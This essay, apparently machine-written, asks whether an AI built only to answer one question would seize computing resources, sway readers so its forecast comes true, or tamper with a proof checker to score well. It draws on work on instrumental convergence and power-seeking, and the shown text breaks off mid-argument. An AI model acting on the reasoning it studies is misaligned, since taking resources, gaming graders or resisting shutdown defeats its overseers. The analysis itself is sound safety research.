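# Whether the Goal of Settling One Question Leads an AI to Act on the World

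## What it means to have the goal of settling one question

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system built only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a journal article on ways to control such systems, defines an oracle as an AI whose only actions in the world are its answers. Researchers have proposed oracles as a cautious way to use very capable AI, since a system that only answers seems to need nothing from its surroundings. Two arguments cast doubt on that. The system might seize resources to find its answer, or it might influence people so that its answer comes true. Both arguments depend on the system's exact goal, which the phrase "answer this question" specifies only loosely.

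### Goals, choices and oracles

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives filing tax returns as an example of an instrumental goal, because people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

Humans have many tangled final goals, but Bostrom argues that an artificial agent could have just one, such as calculating the decimal places of pi forever or counting the grains of sand on Boracay. These examples rest on his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom adds that giving a very intelligent system a goal of one's choosing may be hard in practice. The thesis allows for a very capable agent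 whose only final goal is to settle one question. This agent differs from the pi calculator because its question has an answer, while pi has no last digit.

The arguments also need an account of how an agent gets from goals to actions. The usual one is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though one with serious rivals. A utility function U gives each possible outcome o a number for how much the agent wants it. For each action a, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by that outcome's probability given the action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

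EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose an agent must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a certain company will go bankrupt within a week. It values a true answer at 1 and a false one at 0, and it puts the chance of bankruptcy at 30%. "Yes" has an expected utility of 0.3 and "no" has 0.7, so the agent says "no". Anything the utility function U omits, such as the electricity bill or the shareholders' savings, does not affect the choice. Expected utility theory is an idealisation of a competent agent. It fits some AI systems better than others, and an actual system need not contain anything like U.

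The word "oracle" describes what a system can do, but not what its goal is. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes the worst about the goal. Its oracle can affect the world only through its answers, but gets its highest reward for escaping. Conversely, an agent with money, an internet connection and a fleet of robots could have settling one question as its only final goal. The pure question-answering system in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) is restricted in both ways. It can affect the world only through its answers, and its only goal is to answer correctly.

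### Two example questions

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by extending the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … to complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann's 1859 Manuscript* explains that this is of interest because the closer the zeros lie to that line, the more regularly the prime numbers are spread.

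Riemann published the conjecture in 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the help of the company's AI model Claude, and that two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified the proof.

Long before that, the hypothesis was also used as an example in AI safety. In the AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Computronium*, JoshuaFox describes a thought experiment in which an AI with the end goal of solving the hypothesis converts all the mass it can get into computronium, which is matter rearranged to compute as much as possible. The entry uses this example on the grounds that a purely mathematical goal calls for computation and nothing else.

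The other question is whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, which is one of the cases Everitt and colleagues use. It makes a good contrast because the answer lies in the future and depends on people who may hear the forecast.

### Five goals under one instruction

Philosophers of language disagree about what someone does in asking a question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes some of their positions. John Searle treats asking as a kind of request. He distinguishes real questions, which are requests for information, from exam questions, which are requests for the hearer to display knowledge. Lennart Åqvist treats a question as a command to the hearer to cause the asker to know the answer. Many theorists also hold that an answer can be false. On this view, "Gerald Ford" and "Jimmy Carter" are both answers to the question of who was president of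 the United States in 1978, though only "Jimmy Carter" is correct.

An instruction to an AI system carries the same ambiguity. At least five final goals fit the words "answer this question":

1. Knowing: the system itself comes to know the truth.
2. Correct output: the system outputs a correct answer.
3. Score: the answer scores well with whatever grades it.
4. Informing: the questioner comes to know the truth.
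5. Match: the answer agrees with what later happens.

A system with the goal of knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can reach that goal by working out a proof and understanding that it is a proof, even if it never outputs anything. The goal of outputting the correct answer is in one way far easier to reach. The question is yes-or-no and the right answer is yes, so a program that printed "yes" in 1990 reached this second goal by luck, without knowing anything.

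Someone who wants more than a lucky guess about the Riemann hypothesis can ask for a proof, and can now specify exactly what must be proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a mathematics library for Lean, a programming language in which computers can check proofs. A correct output would then be a valid Lean proof of that statement.

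The score goal depends on a grader. If the grader is Lean's checking program, a valid proof gets full marks, but so would a file that exploited a bug in the checker or tampered with it as it ran. According to Mint, the groups that certified Alpöge's proof guarded against this by using several independent checkers and working from an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

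It is harder to say whether the informing goal has been reached. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any human could read, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint reports that Alpöge wrote of presenting a complete argument before having mastered the mathematics around it. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but few if any could explain why, and the Clay Mathematics Institute regards that understanding as just as important a product of a proof as certainty. If the goal only requires people to know that the hypothesis is true, a system with that goal might have finished on November 21, 2026, when the certification came out. If they must also understand why, it might have years of teaching ahead of it.

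The match goal hardly fits a mathematical question, because no later event affects whether the hypothesis is true. Either the goal is the same as correct output, or "what later happens" has to mean some event, such as mathematicians accepting a proof, and the question becomes a forecast about mathematicians.

The five goals differ more for the bankruptcy question. Until the week ends, there may be nothing to know except a probability, so a system with the goal of knowing the answer and no deadline could achieve it by waiting eight days and reading the news. The goal of correct output needs a standard that applies on the day the system answers, and the natural one is that the system states the probability the evidence supports. By that standard, "30%" can be a correct answer even if the company then goes bankrupt.

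The score goal requires a scoring rule, which is a formula that grades a stated probability against what then happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention a common one, −(F − o)², where o is the announced probability and F is 1 if the company goes bankrupt and 0 if it does not. A system that announces 0.3 loses 0.49 points if the company goes bankrupt and 0.09 otherwise. If the chance of bankruptcy really is 30%, its average loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The average loss would be 0.25 if it announced either 0.5 or 0.1, and no announcement does better than 0.3. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by announcing its actual expectation. The calculation assumes that the chance stays at 30% whatever the forecaster announces.

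An accurate forecast that the investor ignores counts as a failure under the informing goal. Åqvist's account of questions is the closest to this reading. It uses the word "cause", and causing someone to know a thing may take persuasion and good timing as well as truth. The match goal does not depend on what the investor believes. The system succeeds if it says "yes" and the company fails, or if it says "no" and the company survives, whether it foresaw the outcome or helped to produce it.

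Knowing and correct output are epistemic goals, meaning goals of knowing, believing or reporting what is true. A world-directed goal is a goal that some state of the world outside the system come about. The informing goal is also world-directed, because the questioner's mind is part of that outside world. The score goal is world-directed whenever the grader is outside the system. The match goal is a hybrid, because it can be met either by choosing an answer that fits the event or by changing the event to fit the answer.

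### Fixed questions and reader-dependent questions

Some questions have answers that no announcement can change, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose answers do not depend on anyone's knowing them if people will read the oracle's answers. They consider the worst questions to be those where an oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely simply by naming it.

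One of their numerical examples shows how the correct answer to a question can depend on whether people read the forecast. A fictional company will make a profit of 6 if the oracle stays silent. If the oracle publishes a forecast, investors and consumers react to it, and the company's profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 then leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, although it would have been right if nobody had read it.

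This division differs from the one between mathematics and forecasting. The date of the next solar eclipse is a forecast, but it is fixed. "Will mathematicians accept a proof of this conjecture by the end of next year?" sounds mathematical, but the answer depends on readers, since a confident "yes" might lead a hundred people to work on it. In intermediate cases, readers' reactions change the facts but not the best answer. If an oracle names the stock that will perform best next week and investors buy it, the stock may outperform the others by a larger margin. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" when the best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or leaves a blank, and they count such questions among the good ones.

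### Where the goal could reach beyond the question

A goal about a single question could come to involve the rest of the world either while the system is finding an answer or afterwards, through the answer's effects.

Searching for an answer takes information, time, and computing power, which requires hardware and energy. This is true for all five goals, whether the question is fixed or depends on its readers. The effects of the answer matter only for some combinations of goal and question. Even for a purely mathematical question, they matter under the score goal because the answer affects the grader, and under the informing goal because it affects the questioner. Under the match goal, they matter only if the question depends on its readers, because the answer can then change the event itself. If a system aims at correct output on a fixed question, nothing that happens after the output affects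 its success, so only the search could lead it to act on the world. *Dreams of Friendliness* raises the issue by asking whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of answering, and whether it cares about them in the way its questioner does.

Everitt and colleagues give this division a formal counterpart. They draw an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects among the agent's decision, the things around it and its utility. The agent has an intervention incentive on an item in the diagram if being able to set that item would raise the highest expected utility it could achieve. In their main example, a program recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness and uses a step counter to estimate how active the user is. Better firmware for the step counter would make the program's recommendation better informed, and they call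 this an incentive for information. More exercise would raise the user's fitness whatever the program recommended, and they call this an incentive for direct control.

The things an oracle needs for its search correspond to the firmware, and the things its answer changes correspond to the exercise. Everitt and colleagues diagram a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its answer turns out to be correct, and in that diagram the system has an incentive to control the state of the world. The parallel is weaker for the search. Their definition assumes that the agent already makes the best possible use of its information, so it would gain nothing from extra computing power, but computing power is most of what the search needs when the question is mathematical.

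In this technical sense, an agent has an incentive to influence something if having that influence would help it. This also doesn't predict what the agent will do. If none of the agent's decisions can affect the thing, the incentive has no effect, and Everitt and colleagues compare it to a person's wish that gravity were weaker.

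## How a mathematical question could lead to seizing resources

Since about 1990, AI researchers have told versions of a story in which a machine working on a mathematical question takes far more matter and energy for its computers than anyone intended.

### From perfect chess to the Riemann hypothesis

The oldest version of this argument is about chess. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation from around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory who was then chairing Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that converting the universe's resources into computers could be a subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. Drexler wrote this down some 25 years later and mentioned the discussions again in a talk, *Reframing superintelligence* (2018).

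Chess is a finite game, so a program with enough hardware could work backwards from every possible final position to find a best move in all the others. No existing computer comes close to doing this, so a machine whose only goal is perfect play has a use for more computers.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* credits Minsky with the Riemann hypothesis version as well. According to Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence*, an AI designed to solve the hypothesis might decide to take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. The article's other example is a machine that takes the same resources to make paper clips.

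*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length proposal for designing AI that benefits people, called the story the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. In its version, the machine turns the whole solar system into computronium (matter organized for computing) and exterminates humanity in the process. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless it is designed very carefully, and that AI systems will have a drive to acquire resources.

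Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the Riemann story as an example of "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a post for a reading group on the book, defines this as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure in pursuit of some goal, at humanity's expense. None of these writers reports an experiment, so the story's plausibility depends on the argument behind it.

### The argument in five premises

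Suppose that a system's only final goal is to output a valid proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis. It values success at 1 and everything else at 0, which makes the expected utility of a plan equal to the probability that the plan succeeds. The argument that it will take resources then has five premises:

1. More computing raises the chance of success.
2. Only success counts.
3. The system can get more computing.
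4. It loses nothing it values by taking it.
5. It has time to put it to use.

If all five premises are true, a plan with more computing power has a higher expected utility than the same plan with less, so the system chooses it. The same reasoning applies to each additional computer until one of the premises is no longer true.

For example, suppose each unit of computing independently has a 10% chance of finding the proof. The chance that c units all fail is 0.9^c, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.9^c. The table shows how this chance grows with c. Suppose also that if the system tries to get another unit, people might notice and switch it off before it has found anything. The last column gives the highest risk of this at which the attempt still improves the system's chance of success.

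| Units of computing | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit | Highest risk worth taking for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 percentage points | 47% |
| 10 | 65% | 3.5 points | 5% |
| 44 | 99% | 0.1 points | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.0003 points | 0.0003% |

The gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. A person would probably stop at around 44 units because they have other uses for computers, but this system has none. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that the benefit of converting the whole solar system may be extremely minor, but that conversion is still desirable if the system's goals take no account of what is already there.

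In the example, "helping" a goal means raising the probability of reaching it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and the probabilistic account is only one of several. It is the natural choice here because expected utility reduces to the probability of success.

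Steven Pinker has objected, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, that forecasts of this sort project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a wish to dominate, but the five premises include no such wish, since the system would seek computers only as a means to a proof.

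### Computing, access and risk

Whether more computing helps depends on the method. A program could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length and have a proof checker test each one. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the number of strings by 100, so a hundred times as much hardware lets the search reach strings one symbol longer. The Sun has about 2 × 10^30 times the mass of a one-kilogram computer, but 10^30 times as much hardware would lengthen the strings the search could reach by only 15 symbols. The actual formal proof is some 17 million lines long, far too long for such a search to find.

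Another method is to calculate the zeros of the zeta function one after another and look for one off the critical line. This could refute the Riemann hypothesis but not prove it. If the hypothesis is true, a system that relied on this method would search forever, and extra computers would let it check zeros faster but not settle the question.

The 0.9^c example makes extra computing more useful than it is with either of these methods. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that the system's approach can never produce a proof, however long it runs. The chance of success becomes 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^c), which never passes 60%, but each unit of computing still raises it. Even a very small increase is reason enough to acquire more computing if doing so has no downside and nothing else matters to the system.

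The argument assumes that the system can get more computing, which designers can influence. Drexler contrasts a dangerous path, on which a superintelligent system forms long-range goals and plans with global scope, with a safer one, on which specialised systems perform computations "using assigned resources" and deliver answers. An oracle that can only print text would have to persuade somebody to bring it more machines, while an agent with a bank account could rent them. Converting a solar system requires engineering that nobody has, and *Superintelligence 12* notes that failures this bad presuppose enough success to build an unprecedentedly competent agent.

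A system that counts only success doesn't care about stolen property or dead people for their own sake, which partly supports the claim that taking computers has no downside for it. But taking things can also endanger success. The table's last column shows that with one unit, the system would accept almost even odds of being caught in return for a second, while with 44 units it would decline a theft that carried a risk of one in 500. Such a system is reckless when it has little and very cautious when it has a lot, so it would take the last asteroid only if nobody left could stop it.

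### How a means becomes the only end

Yudkowsky thought it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" to deliberately build a system for which only a proof counts, but he also thought people were prone to milder forms of the same error.

On this diagnosis, people who ask for a proof want it as a means to something else. They may be curious about prime numbers or want to use the result in other work, and they want to go on living afterwards. The instruction mentions only the proof, so the asker's subgoal becomes the machine's final goal, without its wider purpose. Yudkowsky mentions two things that go missing: solving the problem requires somebody to report the answer to, and the asker doesn't want the answer badly enough to kill six billion people for it.

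How much is lost depends on which goal the system ends up with. It doesn't need readers if its goal is only to output a correct answer. If its goal is to inform the questioner, it has to keep that person alive and able to follow the proof. That would prevent, or at least postpone, the extermination in Yudkowsky's version, but it would not protect anyone else or stop the system from taking everything the questioner can live without.

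Yudkowsky also considers a machine that wants to help people and solves the hypothesis because somebody asked. It could still cause the disaster by failing to think far enough ahead. He considers this much less worrying, for three reasons. A crude check on how many grams of matter a plan affects would prompt the machine to examine the consequences more carefully. An AI clever enough to convert the solar system is also clever enough to notice that doing so isn't friendly. And if AI systems were prone to such mistakes, researchers would see many smaller ones in the laboratory first.

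In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a related argument about present-day systems. The argument starts from Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligent system that has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and gives everyone tumours so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model already well behind the best, whether it would infect everyone to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad argues that designers no longer have to write a goal as a single line of code, because a language model has learned a great deal about what people mean and what they object to.

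*Superintelligence 12* gives one reply, Bostrom's, that a very intelligent system may know what its makers meant and still have the goal they gave it. The other reply is that a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes rewards the wrong thing. He cites an agent that put a bucket over its head because it was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. But he argues that no known error is nearly as large as a catastrophe would require.

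This argument seems right for a system to which only success counts. A system with slightly wrong values, such as one that cares a little too much about green tea, does not meet that premise. The premise is extreme, and a system trained on human writing and then on many different tasks is unlikely to meet it. A system whose training rewards only finished proofs is more likely to meet it, although even then the reward need not become the system's goal.

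### Theorems about power

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with proofs that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. The best-known result is in Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, giving less weight to later rewards. The power of a state is, roughly, how well the agent could do starting from there, averaged over the different ways rewards could be assigned to states.

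For example, suppose an agent can reach one of three final states, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. It can go directly to A, or to a junction where it chooses between B and C. There are six ways to assign the values. A is best in two of them, and either B or C is best in the other four. The agent therefore does best by going to the junction under two thirds of the possible goals, because the junction leads to more final states.

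The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions. If the first region contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the second, then at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. A machine that is switched off stays in one state forever, which is the smallest possible region, so most rewards favour staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that give nearly full weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

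An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) is closer to the Riemann story. It divides the world into regions, and the agent decides how to distribute resources among them and how to use what each region yields. In this model, an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region can still gain by stripping it of resources and using them elsewhere. This is the argument from the five premises in mathematical form, and it depends on similar assumptions: the agent is indifferent to the region, and the resources are useful and easy to take.

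Turner and colleagues' theorem is about proportions of goals, so it is less relevant to a one-question goal than one might expect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers most reward functions, not all, and a one-question goal is a single reward function. If A is the state in which the system has output a proof, the system goes to A, however many places lie beyond the junction. It has a reason to stay switched on while it is still looking for the proof, but that is clear without a theorem. Yudkowsky adds that this reason ends once the system has reached a goal that no later event can undo, because its survival then has no further value to it.

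An action that leads to more power, in Turner's sense, is not always the better choice, either. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which moving north leads to a state with power 3/4 and moving northeast leads to one with power 2/3. But when rewards are drawn at random, north is the best move only a third of the time.

### What the critics dispute

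One of Thorstad's objections to the theorem is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single "off" state with an enormous network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. Most goals now favour Dreamland by Turner and colleagues' way of counting. If agents would go there, the danger is easy to fix. If they would not, because the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

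A system whose goal is to find a proof would ignore Dreamland, whatever its size, because it contains no proof. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the argument from counting but not the five premises, which specify the system's goal and don't depend on any claim about what most goals favour.

Another of Thorstad's objections does apply to the Riemann story. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about AI systems by comparing them to nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every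 competitor.

If only success counts, the system has nothing to weigh against even a tiny gain from taking more computers, so the strength of its desire for power is irrelevant. A system that also gave some weight to other people's property would stop taking computers once the gain from another one fell below that weight. Much of the disagreement about the Riemann story is over the premise that only success counts.

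Critics also doubt that an AI's goals should be treated as a random draw. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the random draw for the sake of argument and works out what follows from decision theory alone. The result is a set of biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires, but these make a random agent only somewhat more likely to choose that way. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might even close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, also mentions the objection that desires are not randomly drawn, since training a system for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely than the countless other desires it could have had.

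That last point is less reassuring here than it is for worries about strange and arbitrary goals, because the Riemann story begins with an AI that strongly wants to do its assigned task. It remains uncertain whether training would produce only that desire. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring any system's goal from its training.

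*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for nearly any goal. The paper measures power by the range of gambles an agent can choose from, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position widens this range "in every direction" compared with another, every expected-utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others will want the wider range. This is because the wider range includes the best gamble from the narrower one and every gamble close to it, including a better one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better outcome.

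Tarsney gives computing power as one example of a resource that could widen the range in this way, but says that this involves quite a bit of idealisation. Real acquisitions usually open some possibilities and close others. Much less idealisation is needed for a one-question agent, because it cares only about settling its question. In the worked example, the eleventh unit raises the chance of success by 3.5 percentage points, and the agent doesn't care what other possibilities it closes off.

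Gallow objects that if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, calling it useful is a tautology. Tarsney replies that the result has consequences for behaviour, since an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will also take some risk to reach it. The last column of the table gives examples of how much risk.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power predicts what a random agent will choose, because agents want different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes terrible wants to make the few good ones more likely, while one that finds most outcomes fine wants protection against the few bad ones. A system searching for a proof could move from the first aim to the second, seeking better odds while success is unlikely and mainly trying to avoid interruption once it is likely.

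Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It is much less useful in a world like the present one, where pursuing power is risky and even the most powerful individuals cannot get close to controlling everything. An agent can also have power without taking any from others. In Tarsney's example, very deferential friends are ordering a pizza, and each of them could get any topping by asking for it. Matter can't be shared this way, because the same atoms can't be part of both a farm and a computer. In the full Riemann story, people do lose something, but only once the system has used up whatever is spare.

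### When thinking beats hardware

Besides adding computers, the only option considered so far, the system could improve its chances by waiting or by looking for a better method. Both are alternatives to taking hardware.

Let one unit be one computer running for one day. One computer that runs for 44 days then has the same chance of success as 44 computers that run for one day. If the system has no deadline and no preference for succeeding sooner, it can leave its single computer running, and its chance of success will approach 100%. More hardware helps only if something limits the time, if the computer might break or lose power, or if the problem needs more memory than the computer has. So the premise that the system has time should specify that it has enough to use new computers but too little for the original one to suffice.

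Getting hardware takes time too. Suppose the system can stop searching for six days to build a second computer. With a deadline of 10 days, it would get 2 × 4 = 8 units of work from building and 10 from searching straight away, so building would lower its chance of success from 65% to 57%. With a deadline of 30 days, building would give it 48 units instead of 30 and raise its chance from 96% to 99.4%. With a deadline of 300 days, it is almost certain to succeed either way. *Superintelligence 12* makes the general point that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make investing in infrastructure less valuable relative to working directly on the problem.

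A better method can help as much as a lot of extra hardware. If the system has 10 units and finds an approach that raises each unit's chance of finding a proof from 10% to 30%, its overall chance rises from 65% to 97%. It would need 34 units to do as well with the old approach. Even if looking for the new approach uses up half of the 10 units, the search improves the overall chance of a proof if it has a better than 57% chance of working. The remaining five units would have an 83% chance of finding a proof if the search works and a 41% chance if it fails.

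The gap between methods can be far larger in mathematics. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argues that progress in algorithms, including those for proving theorems, generally comes from finding some simplifying structure in the problem. When a computer searches through all strings of symbols for a proof, a single useful lemma could save more work than a star's mass of computers could do.

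It is also somewhat inconsistent to imagine a machine that can rebuild the solar system but still needs to do so to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was found before anyone could dismantle a planet, so thinking was clearly the shorter route for a system at that stage. The story is more plausible if the question is much harder or the extra hardware is much easier to get. Renting servers or breaking into other people's machines could take an afternoon, which is a small part of a long search.

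Even after the system has found the best method it can, another computer running that method still raises its chance of success. But thinking well can end the search before the larger acquisitions are worth starting. Once the system has its proof, more computers are of no use unless it still doubts that the proof is correct.

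## Why finding the answer may not end the pursuit, and whether limits help

Once a system has output a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, no later event can change the fact that it did. Yudkowsky called goals of this kind "once-off" goals, and his definition requires that nothing, including time travel, can undo them once they are achieved. On a hopeful view, the machine in the Riemann story is therefore dangerous only while it searches, because it has no goal left to pursue afterward.

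Whether a goal is once-only depends on its wording. If the goal is that the system comes to know the answer, the system is finished as soon as it knows. If the goal is that the system knows the answer, the system has a reason to keep itself running after finding it, because somebody could erase its memory. The goal of informing the questioner is ambiguous in the same way, since people forget things and die. Outputting a correct answer is the clearest case of a once-only goal.

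Once a system has finished its task and every action has the same value, it can no longer choose between actions by comparing their values. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* gives three likely outcomes. The system may become inactive. It may keep pursuing one or more of its old subgoals, because the change in the main goal never reached the parts of the program that handle subgoals. Or it may act at random, which Yudkowsky compares to an epileptic fit. A self-modifying system that made random changes to its own code would soon destroy itself unless it was also good at repairing itself.

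The bad outcome for the Riemann machine would be locking on to its main subgoal of getting more computers. An ordinary program avoids this with one line of code that ends the run after it prints an answer. But a capable system that expects the run to end has a reason to make very sure of its answer before printing it.

### Why a nearly certain answer leaves something to do

Bostrom's *Is the default outcome doom?* (2014), a chapter of *Superintelligence*, argues that such a system might never treat its goal as finished. Bostrom's example is an AI with the goal of making at least one million paperclips. It might continue after making a million because its evidence about how many paperclips exist is fallible. If it reasons well, it never puts the probability of failure at exactly zero, and it can lower that probability slightly by making more paperclips, without giving up anything it values.

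Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips doesn't help. Extra paperclips would now spoil the result, but the AI could count and recount the ones it has, inspect each for defects, and build computronium to work out whether it has overlooked something, such as the possibility that it hallucinated the whole batch. *Superintelligence 12* makes the same argument with only ten paperclips.

A proof leaves similar doubts. Suppose the system has finished a proof and assigns probability 0.999999 to its being correct. The remaining one in a million covers slips in the reasoning, bugs in the checking software and hardware faults. If one more unit of computing would halve this doubt by finding and repairing errors, the chance of success would rise by 0.0000005. The next unit would add half that much, and all the checking the system could ever do would add at most a millionth of the answer's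 value. If the system loses nothing by computing more, even these gains are a reason to continue.

Now suppose that the utility function subtracts 0.001, a thousandth of the answer's value, for each unit of computing. The penalty for the next check is 2,000 times its gain, so the system stops. It would have stopped much earlier, because a check that halves the doubt is worth running only while the doubt is above 0.002.

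The same penalty on computing also ends the search for a proof. In the earlier example, c units of computing find a proof with probability 1 − 0.9^c, so the next unit raises that probability by 0.1 × 0.9^c. The 44th unit adds 0.00108, slightly more than the penalty for using it, and the 45th adds 0.00097, slightly less. The system therefore stops at 44 units, with a 99% chance of success.

Bostrom's argument therefore holds only if the extra effort has no downside for the AI, or almost none. He allows for this by making an exception for goals that penalise strategies with very wide-ranging effects. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the hopeful case. It questions why an AI with a paperclip factory would subjugate humanity if its goal were to build exactly one paperclip. A limited goal limits what the AI could gain from a takeover. The system with the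 nearly certain proof could gain at most one millionth of the value of the answer. Almost any downside would outweigh that gain, but only if the system counts something as a downside.

A system of this kind could be more reckless after answering than before. While it was searching, the risk of being caught held it back, because being switched off could have kept it from answering. After the output, it has nothing to lose by being switched off. If a corrected proof would still count, the system could try to seize a data centre for more checking even with a 99% chance of failure, since a failed attempt would leave it no worse off.

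If only the first answer counts, the system has to do all useful checking before it answers. If it were switched off during that time, it would lose nearly everything, so for a gain of 0.0000005 it would accept a shutdown risk of about one in two million. After it answers, the only remaining doubt is whether the answer was actually sent.

An actual program might stop checking simply because of rounding. The usual format for decimal numbers in computers has no value between 1 − 1.1 × 10^−16 and 1. After the doubt had halved about 35 times, the program would round its chance of success up to 1 and calculate no gain from another check. Relying on this would be unwise, because a program that stored the doubt instead of the chance of success could represent far smaller differences.

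### Stopping at a confidence threshold

The simplest remedy is to let the system stop when it is confident enough. With a threshold of 95%, the search in the example ends at 29 units, and the remaining doubt gives the system no reason to continue.

However, the system must be able to reach the threshold. In the earlier variant where the system's approach may be hopeless, its chance of success never passes 60%. If the rule lets it stop only at 95%, it never stops, and more computers are as useful to it as they are to a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The rule needs a second way for the system to finish, such as reporting that it doesn't know the answer once it has done a certain amount of work.

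Bostrom raises a different problem. Suppose the system looks through possible plans and accepts the first that has at least a 95% chance of success. This threshold doesn't limit the scale of a plan, so running 29 units passes, but so does seizing every computer on Earth. If the first plan the system considers is to make success as probable as possible, it will accept that plan.

How serious this is depends on the order in which the system considers plans. A system that started with the plans that use the fewest resources would reach the 29-unit plan long before it considered global theft, but ordering plans this way already requires a measure of resource use. A system that started with the plans people usually make would probably be fairly safe too, but Bostrom warns that a plan that seems natural to people may not seem natural to a superintelligence.

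### Whether satisficers become maximisers

The economist Herbert Simon said that people satisfice, meaning they choose an option that is good enough and move on. A designer could put a "good enough" standard into an AI's goal or into the way it chooses.

Bostrom's example of building a limit into the goal is an AI that treats any number of paperclips from 999,000 to 1,001,000 as complete success. It still maximises the probability that the number is in that range, so it still has a reason to keep counting. The goal of settling one question already has such a limit, because a correct answer is worth 1 and nothing is worth more. Telling the Riemann machine that any valid proof will do would therefore not change how it acts.

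If "good enough" is part of the way of choosing, the system accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a target. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that this is unstable in a system that can rewrite itself. Writing E for the expected value, Armstrong's claim is roughly:

E(U, if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U)

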